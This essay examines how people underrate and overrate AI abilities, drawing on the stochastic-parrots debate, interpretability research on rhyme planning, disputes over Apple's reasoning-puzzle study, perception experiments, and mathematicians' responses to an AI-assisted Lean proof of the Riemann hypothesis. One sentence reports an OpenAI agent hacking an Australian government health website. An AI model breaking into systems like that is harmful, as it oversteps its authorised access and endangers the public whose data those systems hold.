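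The other mistake, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to decide that a machine lacks an ability because it works differently from a human. Millière and Rathkopf think the machine should be judged by whether its method is general. A program that looks up sums in a table can't add, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table, while a program with a general method can add even if no human would do it that way. By this standard, Hofstadter was right to say that Deep Blue's victory showed no general intelligence, because Deep Blue's method was useless outside chess. GPT-6 Astra would be harder to dismiss in the same way. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan its moves, and that on 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer moves than the median person.

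Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers who underrate models mostly do so because they reasonably want to resist the opposite error of seeing human qualities in machines. This motive is very different from wounded pride. A researcher who has watched colleagues embarrass themselves over a chatbot may demand too much evidence for fear of doing the same.

### Reading too much into results

The opposite error, overstating what models can do, is common too. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) objects mainly to conclusions people draw from patterns inside models. In 2023 researchers found they could predict a place's location from a language model's internal activity when it processed the place's name. Some readers took this as a sign that the model understood geography. But Altmeyer and colleagues recovered a rough world map from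 a small neural network they hadn't trained at all. They had fed it noisy coordinates along with other data, and enough of the location information passed through the network for them to recover the map.

They also built a tool that predicted inflation from a model's internal response to sentences by central bankers. The tool also predicted higher inflation when a sentence described growing numbers of birds, and lower inflation when it described shrinking numbers. It had apparently learned to respond to words about rising and falling. They reasoned that sentences about birds would have made no difference if the model had understood the economy.

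These experiments are a good reason not to infer understanding from such patterns, but they say much less about capabilities.

Altmeyer and colleagues point out that people also have motives for overrating AI. People are more inclined to see human qualities in things when they are lonely, or when they want to feel that they can understand and control a confusing technology. Researchers who need publications and companies that need sales have a motive to overrate AI too. Altmeyer and colleagues propose stating precisely what "intelligence" or "AGI" means, and designing tests that a machine without it would be likely to fail.

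Agreement on those definitions will be difficult. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use it often have different goals in mind. Two people who watch a machine pass the same test can therefore each sincerely believe that the other has changed the standard.

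## The claim that AI is "just" a machine

A person can accept a test, accept that a machine passed it, and still dismiss the result because the machine is just autocomplete, just statistics or just a program. Applied to writing software, the argument goes like this:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. Nothing that only predicts the next word can write working software.
3. Therefore, a language model can't write working software.

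Together, the two premises imply that language models can't write working software. Models do write working software, so at least one premise is false. People who argue this way usually defend the first premise, often with accurate details about how language models work, and leave the second unstated. But the argument needs the second, because a fact about how a system works doesn't rule out any ability without a further claim about what such a system can't do.

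The first premise is true at one level of description. A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. But one can describe any source of text in this way, because the probability of a passage of n words is always

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

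where each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. The equation holds for a novelist's sentences too, and it puts no limit on what she knows or how far ahead she plans.

Predicting the next word well can take much more than shallow patterns. The most reliable way to predict what follows "3,418 plus 2,967 equals" is to add the numbers. The second premise sounds plausible because "predicts the next word" makes people think of the suggestions on a phone, which do come from shallow patterns. In the first premise, "only" means that the model's output consists of predictions, but in the second it means that nothing clever goes into making them.

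The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to describe a complex system: by its physical workings, by what it is designed to do, and by its beliefs and goals. A chess computer can be described as a set of electrical circuits, as a program for finding good moves, or as an opponent that wants to protect its queen. Describing the circuits leaves out nothing physical, but it would hardly help anyone predict the next move. Similarly, a brain can be described as neurons firing, and a person can understand French even though no single neuron does.

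The linguist Emily Bender distrusts comparisons between brains and language models. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". She replies that people have always described the mind in terms of the technology of their day, such as hydraulic machinery in the 17th century and pianos in the 19th, so the idea that the brain is a computer may be one more fashion. This is a good answer to Altman's implication that people and chatbots work in similar ways. But the point about neurons doesn't require brains to be computers, because however brains work, nobody could work out whether a person speaks French from a list of what the smallest parts of their brain do.

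### Form without meaning

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", but much of the paper is about other things, including the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models and the risks of training them on text that nobody has checked.

Bender's 2026 article gives a fuller version of the sceptical case, which begins with how people understand each other. She argues that a listener works out what the speaker must have been trying to convey by considering what the speaker knows and believes and what the two of them have in common, rather than simply decoding the words. Making sense of language therefore involves imagining a mind behind it. People do this automatically, so they also do it when the text comes from a machine.

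Bender's main example is ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?". Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and some psychologists hoped to use it to make therapy more widely available. Bender accepts that modern chatbots are more complex, but says they too only manipulate the form of language, and that their users supply the meaning.

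Psychologists call the habit of seeing minds in fluent machines the ELIZA effect. It is a strong reason not to treat a chatbot's fluency as evidence that it has a mind. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an ability that people can check without interpreting any text, such as writing a program that runs, because seeing a mind in the chatbot doesn't affect whether the program works.

Bender also considers "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a proposal for a 1956 summer project, when they needed a name that would cover several unrelated problems, appeal to funders and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Companies now use it for systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and write text. Bender argues that sharing one name makes these separate systems, built for separate purposes, seem like a single thing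 that can learn to do anything.

She is right that a chess program's success is not evidence of what a chatbot can do, but language models themselves have become much more general. In The Argument's reply to Harper, the writer describes asking Claude to find and install an older language model on her computer while, in another window, it edited the code of a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. The same model did both jobs, though this is one person's experience. A reader replied that he had asked a Claude model to add a major feature to a project and spent so long hunting for its mistakes that he saved no time.

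Bender's most direct challenge to AI's capabilities is in a footnote. She writes that claims about what models can do extrapolate from their scores on a limited set of test questions. Without a theory of how a system gets its answers, she argues, nobody can justify the extrapolation, and what testers call "reasoning" may be something else. This is a sound objection to saying that a model "can reason" because it passed a reasoning test, but not to the narrower claim that it passed. We also have no complete theory of how people write software, yet employers hire programmers based on their past work.

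### Training beyond word prediction

The Argument disputes the first premise. Its writer installed GPT-2, a 2019 model, in a version trained only to predict text. When she asked it who was president in 1880, it continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire, instead of answering. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as more text to continue.

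Developers train modern chatbots in further stages. In *instruction tuning*, they train the model to follow the instructions in a prompt. In *reinforcement learning*, they reward the responses they prefer, such as accurate answers and refusals of harmful requests. The Argument concludes that it is false to call ChatGPT a next-word predictor, and that it is better described as a machine for finding the response its makers would most approve of.

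One reader objected that every language model, at every stage, still predicts the next token. Further training only changes which tokens it considers likely, and nearly all of its information comes from the first stage. He has a point. The comparison with GPT-2 also makes the later stages look more important than they are, because GPT-2 is tiny by modern standards and a large model fresh from the same stage would have done much better. (The writer acknowledges that it is weak.)

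But the reader and the writer are arguing about the first premise, and the reader could win that argument without showing that there is anything chatbots can't do. If further training can change a model's predictions until they form a working program, then a next-token predictor can write working programs.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes research that looked inside a language model to see what goes into its predictions. It explains that people don't program a model's methods directly. The model develops them during training, and even its makers don't understand most of them.

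In one experiment, the researchers gave a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They found that patterns of activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing one word after another and finding a rhyme only when it reached the end.

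Finding such a pattern isn't enough to show that the model uses it, as Altmeyer and colleagues demonstrated with their untrained network. So the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", and the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in that word 70 per cent of the time.

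TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted this result with the view that AI models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. One version of that view is that a system that produces one word at a time can't plan ahead. The result refutes that version, because Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead to produce its output one word at a time.

The finding has limits. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because their tools missed some plans or because the model doesn't always plan. They also found that the model combined sophisticated methods with cruder ones. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it identified the state as Texas and then the capital as Austin, but it also used a shortcut that skipped the middle step. Anthropic sells the model and benefits if people think it is clever. Planning a rhyme also doesn't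 require consciousness, or even knowing what the rhyming word refers to.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many people took as proof that AI models only appear to reason. The researchers tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

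Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. At around eight disks, or 255 moves, the models' accuracy collapsed. As the puzzles neared that size, the models began to write less working, though they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises.

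*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) describes how critics took Apple's reasoning paper as proof that the models were "mere stochastic parrots". Others defended the models just as quickly. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison thought the puzzles resembled other trick questions that expose models' weaknesses, and that the models ran out of room to answer.

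The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen made three main objections:

- **Length.** Models were stopping because the full list of moves was too long. In one replication, a model explained that the pattern continued but that it would stop there.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to do the impossible.
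- **Typing instead of reasoning.** When Lawsen asked models for a *program* that would solve a 15-disk tower, they nearly always succeeded.

The objection about length is mostly wrong. By Lawsen's own estimate, each move takes about ten tokens, so the eight-disk solution needs about 2,550. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed 64,000. Lawsen noticed the gap and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move on eight disks came at around move 40, which a choice to stop early doesn't explain. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

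Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. Apple's revised paper drops them, calling them "less suitable" for testing planning without plainly admitting that they had no solution. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 100 pairs easily with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

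The success with programs is harder to interpret. Lawsen took it as evidence of intact reasoning, but admitted running too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model might have memorized one. Even a memorized program would be useful to someone who needs to solve a 15-disk tower.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the collapse. Its researchers gave models an explicit rule for choosing each move on a ten-disk tower and saw the same collapse as the sequences got longer. They found that the results fitted an accumulation of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning. If the chance of getting each move right is p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all m moves right is pᵐ. This falls very quickly as m increases:

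| Disks | Moves | All correct, if 99% of moves are right | All correct, if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would therefore seem to lose its reasoning somewhere between five and ten disks, even if its reasoning had not changed. This also explains why being told the method didn't help, since knowing a method doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake sooner on 12 disks than on ten.

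*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose models include the later GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, still describes a sharp collapse on long Hanoi puzzles. But in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system made of many language models solved the 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It split the task into single moves and had the models vote on each one. This suggests that the failures came from small errors, because voting removes random mistakes but can't supply an ability that all the models lack.

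In mid-2025, a leading model working alone couldn't reliably write out 255 correct moves. This was a real limit, and people who pointed it out weren't denying anything. Critics moved to the claim that AI is "just" a machine when they treated this limit as proof that the models couldn't reason at all. They then saw no need to look at what else the models could do, though models with this weakness were already writing useful programs.

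### Ability without understanding

Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models use programming tools, because a model can use a tool well without understanding the problem. They cited the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following written rules, so well that people outside think he is fluent. Searle concluded that following rules isn't the same as understanding. Philosophers still argue about that, but the thought experiment assumes that the man's answers are good, so it can't be a reason to think that a machine's answers are bad.

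A "just" claim may therefore be right about understanding or consciousness without showing anything about what a machine can do. spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (October 2026) argued that simulating a mental capacity isn't the same as having it, and that words such as "thinks" and "hallucinates" make people forget the difference. This difference matters a great deal for pain, since a machine that simulates pain may feel nothing, but much less for arithmetic, where an answer is correct even if the machine only simulated working it out. The magazine was responding to news that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health website. It blamed human stupidity and perhaps poor security, but it called the breach serious and didn't claim that the agent had only simulated it.

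The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* argues that people who dismiss language models as parrots or "mathy maths" are defending words such as "thinking" and "understanding" that nobody had ever defined properly. That may be true, but if nobody knows what understanding is, enthusiasts can't treat a good essay by Claude as proof that Claude has it.

Understanding can still matter to ability, because it affects which other tasks a system is likely to manage. Bender gives the example of a sentence about police who denied protesters a permit because "they" feared violence. To translate it into French, the translator has to know whether "they" means the police or the protesters, since the French pronoun may differ. Bender accepts that a program can often get this right from patterns in text, but thinks the general case requires knowledge of the world. A sceptic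 can predict from this that a model will fail on sentences unlike any in its training data, and then test the prediction. In that form, the claim that a model only matches patterns is useful and may be correct.

The Argument recommends the opposite rule of thumb, that the best way to predict what Claude will do on almost any computer task is to imagine a very smart, motivated person. This rule fails on Apple's puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but couldn't get past the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Few people would do so well on one and so badly on the other.

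### Does wording change what people believe?

If "just" claims lead people to underrate AI, describing AI as a machine should lower their opinion of it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model generates text. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

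People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings. Ratings of emotional capacities might have had little room to fall, since people outside the companion group rated them at only 1.62. But the same people gave cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, an average of 4.47, which left much more room for a decrease.

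The machine video also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15, against 4.70 for those who saw no video). In a second experiment nine months later, 604 people answered factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. People who had seen the machine video followed these answers 57 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 62 per cent across all groups, but they were as willing as the other groups to follow answers that made sense. Thinking of AI as a machine seems to have made them a little more careful, which is good and isn't a sign of denial.

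In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed the wording more subtly. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and made two versions of each. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years.

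The results from 815 people showed little or no effect. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for a whole set of results. When they combined the two kinds of article, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI would match teachers. A separate group read about the dangers of AI and came away with a lower opinion of its effect on society, so a text could change people's minds in one sitting. Even that text didn't seem to change their overall view of whether AI would replace human work. An earlier experiment, co-authored by Bender, also found that human-like wording made no difference to how much people trusted AI systems.

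Neither experiment is a perfect test. Chen and colleagues asked about mental capacities, not about tasks such as writing software, and Hou and colleagues asked about the future. Each participant saw only one short message, while a newspaper reader may come across the word "autocomplete" for years. And no participant watched an AI do something impressive and then heard that it was only predicting words, which is how people actually use "just" claims. But the results count against the idea that a change of vocabulary is enough to make people deny what AI can do.

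### Comfort

The Argument suggests that the "just" claim is popular because it is reassuring. There is some evidence that it could be reassuring. In the third experiment in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, people found it comforting to read that robots work differently inside. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who saw no video (4.98 versus 4.48). They may have felt relieved, but they may also have enjoyed understanding how something works.

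Both experiments gave people an explanation and measured how they felt. To show that people use "just" claims for comfort, researchers would have to make people feel threatened and see whether they give the explanation themselves. They could tell half of a group of translators that their employer plans to replace them and the other half that their jobs are safe, then show everyone an excellent AI translation. If the threatened translators were more likely to say both that the AI is only matching patterns and that this makes the translation worse, a desire for comfort would be a good explanation for their claims. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment.

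A person's consistency is a clue to whether the objection is motivated. Spam filters and software that looks for cancer in scans also match patterns. Someone who is glad to have both, but dismisses an AI's essay because it is "just pattern-matching", needs another reason to treat the essay differently. He may well have one, since a reader might reasonably want an essay to come from somebody who means it. If he can't think of a reason, he probably disliked the essay for coming from an AI before he thought of the argument.

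The most prominent "just" claims aren't all comforting. spiked uses the argument to calm people down, complaining of a panic about AI breaking free from human control, but Bender uses it to alarm them. She thinks that calling AI systems intelligent helps powerful institutions hide the work of badly paid people, avoid responsibility for their decisions and take control away from everyone else. A wish for reassurance is therefore unlikely to explain her view that chatbots only manipulate words.

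## How professionals judge AI in their own field

Professionals know more than the public about AI's work in their own field, but they also have more to lose. A radiologist who says that AI misreads chest X-rays may know exactly which shadows it gets wrong, may want to protect their job, or both. Mathematics is a good field for separating knowledge from motive, because in 2026 AI helped to solve its most famous problem and computers could check the answer, so nobody had to take the word of a mathematician or an AI company.

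### The Riemann proof

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except one and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and the number of primes up to x, written π(x), is roughly

Li(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt / ln t

Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of where a certain function equals zero, but it is equivalent to saying that this estimate is never far off:

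|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x

for some fixed number C. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the formula gives about 78,627, an error of only 129. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that depend on the hypothesis being true.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A Lean proof spells out every definition and every step, and a fairly simple program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculates that reading all the code would take one person more than 3,500 eight-hour days. But the kernel checks whether the proof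 is valid, so people only need to make sure that the code proves the right theorem and doesn't exploit a fault in the kernel.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). Is the theorem stated correctly? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Is the proof valid? On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four and expressed "full confidence". The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it.

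There were reasons to be suspicious. Alpöge made his announcement the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that he admitted the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive. Claude had also written one of the checkers. Alpöge said he was holding back a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that the number was a joke. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the draft's real length as about 60,000 pages. These are reasons to be careful with Alpöge's account of events, but the proof doesn't depend on his word or on Claude's checker. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the whole proof on the first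 day.

It is harder to check how much of the credit belongs to Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the note, in which Alpöge says that he guided the work towards the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that sells Claude, so a sceptic can fairly wonder whether he was being modest about his own part. The proof demonstrates what an expert and Claude can do together.

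### What the critics objected to

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its formation in September, to protect mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". Members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) counted 1,008 members in October, of whom 654 used no AI in their research. The other third had evidently not made the optional promise. Some of them may just dislike pledges, but anyone who thought AI was useless for mathematics would have given up nothing by promising not to use it.

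The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mixes several kinds of claim:

| Claim in the statement | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| No mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct | Doubt about ability |
| Nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it | Denial of value |
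| The announcement doesn't advance understanding as earlier work did | Denial of value |
| Programs that investigate deep mathematics are now "instruments of power" | Acceptance of ability |
| AI companies control this power and need democratic oversight | Objection to the companies |

Only the claim about certainty casts doubt on what AI did. The association dated its statement 20 November, before the Lean and Mathlib communities had announced their verdict, so the claim was ordinary caution. Anyone who repeats the claim now needs to say what is wrong with the checks, unless "full certainty" means a standard that human proofs don't meet either. For example, after Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a gap that took about a year to repair.

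The association can consistently think a program is very capable and still want more evidence about one proof. These positions can seem contradictory because a program whose proofs nobody could trust would make a poor instrument of power. A thousand mathematicians would also see no need to protect their subject from a machine they thought couldn't do mathematics.

The Association for Human Mathematics' earlier statement about OpenAI also mixes doubt about AI's results with other complaints. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics, which the association's *Statements* (2026) described as "purporting" to solve well-known problems. Mathematicians had reason for some doubt, because a year earlier an OpenAI executive had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems when it had only found solutions already in print. But most of the October statement is about other objections,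 including that nobody had asked for the work, that OpenAI had ignored its own advisers, and that releasing so many files at once demonstrated power rather than scholarship.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal also objected to the companies. Their declaration described a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

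De Toffoli and Duede make the philosophical case against the proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They accept that AI has the ability, and begin by saying that it is proving many important conjectures. Their argument is about what a proof is for. A mathematician whose friend tells her that a theorem is true has to trust the friend, but if the friend gives her a proof, she can in principle check it herself. A proof can do this only if people can understand it and pass it on to each other, and nobody can follow 17 million lines of Lean.

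This is a fair description of what is missing. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the proof is trusting a machine. But De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already trust each other for results outside their own specialities, and a person can read Lean's kernel even if she can't read the proof. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call the Lean code a proof. Someone who refuses can still agree that the hypothesis is true and that Claude helped to establish it.

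The magazine's introduction to the article draws a more cheerful conclusion, that mathematics isn't under threat after all, but this doesn't follow. If universities decide they need fewer mathematicians because AI can settle open questions, a stricter definition of "proof" won't save anyone's job. Readers worried about AI might like the argument because it seems to support the cheerful conclusion, but that doesn't explain why De Toffoli and Duede made it, and they list the fear of losing jobs among the reasonable concerns.

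Mathematicians who accept the result also say that understanding is missing. Buzzard assumes the theorem is true when he remarks that "we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). There is also some evidence that AI proofs differ from human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results used in AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Proofs from separate AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and AI was more likely to depart from the human version when the proofs were more complex. Euclid's geometry is very different from the Riemann hypothesis, and a different proof isn't necessarily a worse one. But these findings suggest that mathematicians who find AI's proofs strange are noticing a real difference.

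### What mathematicians said before AI

Mathematicians had been demanding understanding for decades before November 2026, which weakens any charge that they moved the goalposts.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check far more cases than a person could. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read it through and check it. He thought this one wasn't, so accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of proof to allow something like an experiment. In 1994 the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as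 know the theorem was true.

The critics of the Riemann proof make almost the same complaint. Hardly anyone in 1976 thought Appel and Haken's program was intelligent, so the original complaint can't have been a way to avoid crediting a machine with intelligence. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that such episodes moved the standards of mathematics towards those of the natural sciences, where both argument and experiment count.

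De Toffoli's position also predates the Riemann proof. In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021), she made shareability a condition of mathematical justification, meaning that people with the right training could grasp the argument. Cutts reports that a year before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said that he wouldn't regard a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof and "I just don’t care that that exists". Ellenberg named the exact case in advance, so his standard passes the test of having been stated beforehand, even if a reader finds it stubborn. However, it is a standard for what deserves to be called a proof rather than for what AI can do.

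In August 2026, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) that a computer might soon verify a major result whose proof no human understood well enough to explain. He also said in advance how he thought mathematicians should treat such a proof, which was to regard it as incomplete. He reasons that mathematicians don't just want as many solutions as possible, or they would have to welcome the steady stream of wrong ones that arrives by email. They also want solutions to be checked, explained clearly, digested and accepted by other mathematicians, and finally worked into textbooks, often with a better proof than the first. AI has made it much faster to find and check proofs, so Tao proposes giving less credit for being first and more for the later stages.

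Tao asks his readers to assume that AI will be able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and to decide what they value on that assumption. He observes that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI's abilities is true with whether it is desirable, which describes motivated reasoning well. He also gives legitimate reasons for doubt. Companies announce successes but keep quiet about failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts or how much human help a result took. He cites First Proof as better evidence. In that project, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had never published. Experts refereed the answers from four AI systems, and at least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten.

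One way to check for bias is to see whether mathematicians trusted Lean when it suited them. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, wasn't entirely sure of one of his own proofs and supported an effort to check it in Lean. Johan Commelin, who led the work, feared that he would spend a year or more confirming the proof and people would be unimpressed because Scholze had already proved the result, Quanta Magazine (2021) reports. Lean confirmed the crucial part in 2021. A mathematician who trusted Lean then but doubts it now needs to explain the difference. Saying that AI wrote the new proof isn't enough, because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof. But she can consistently trust Lean in both cases and value Scholze's proof more, since people already understood his argument.

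The charge of moving the goalposts has some force. De Toffoli and Duede say that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs, the kind Lean checks, as a gold standard, and that the flood of AI-made ones might lead mathematicians to articulate a new ideal. That would change the standard after machines had met it. De Toffoli and Duede describe the change openly and give a reason for it. But some mathematicians who now say that formal correctness was never the point presumably praised it when only people could achieve it.

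The Clay Mathematics Institute, by contrast, hasn't changed the rules for its million-dollar Riemann hypothesis prize. It requires publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. It set up the prize in 2000, so its delay in paying for the proof isn't evidence of its opinion of AI.

Mathematicians have also been wrong about what AI would do, and at least one has said so. In 2025 Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, bet at three to one that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best of 2025 at a similar cost. Early in 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose. Someone protecting his status could have kept quiet until 2030. Nor is being surprised by AI much evidence of a motive. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, which has no academic career to defend, put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05 per cent.

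### Status and the value of a theorem

Mathematicians certainly have a motive to play down AI. McBurnett quotes an essay by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who say that mathematics has an "ownership culture" in which people compete to prove theorems first and acquire lasting fame when they do. They compare this to a city that uses gold as money and is suddenly visited by strangers who can make it. Once gold is plentiful, it can't serve as money for long. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says that his views are older.)

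Experts whose standing rests on a skill could protect it by denying that AI really has that skill, or by deciding that their field should have valued something else all along. Prominent mathematicians rarely deny the capability, but the second response is much more common. It looks like Santoro and Monin's AI Effect, in which news of AI made people place more value on distinctively human traits, and it may come partly from the same motive.

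Mathematicians defended the value of explaining and teaching when doing so brought them no advantage. Etingof and Gerovitch recall that Thurston called such activities "non-credit-producing". He had plenty of the usual kind of credit himself and was arguing that the field overvalued it. Tao is in a similar position today, because his proposal would reduce the reward for the kind of work that made him famous. This view could still be convenient for a famous mathematician now that AI can do that work, and no published statement can rule that out.

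Yates openly describes fear and loss, but his case shows that these emotions do not always lead to denial. He had known of the hypothesis since school, and compares losing it to waking up to find that a mountain outside his bedroom window has disappeared, with other landmarks perhaps about to follow. He still accepts the proof, and thinks that AI has overtaken people in perhaps the hardest of human mental pursuits.

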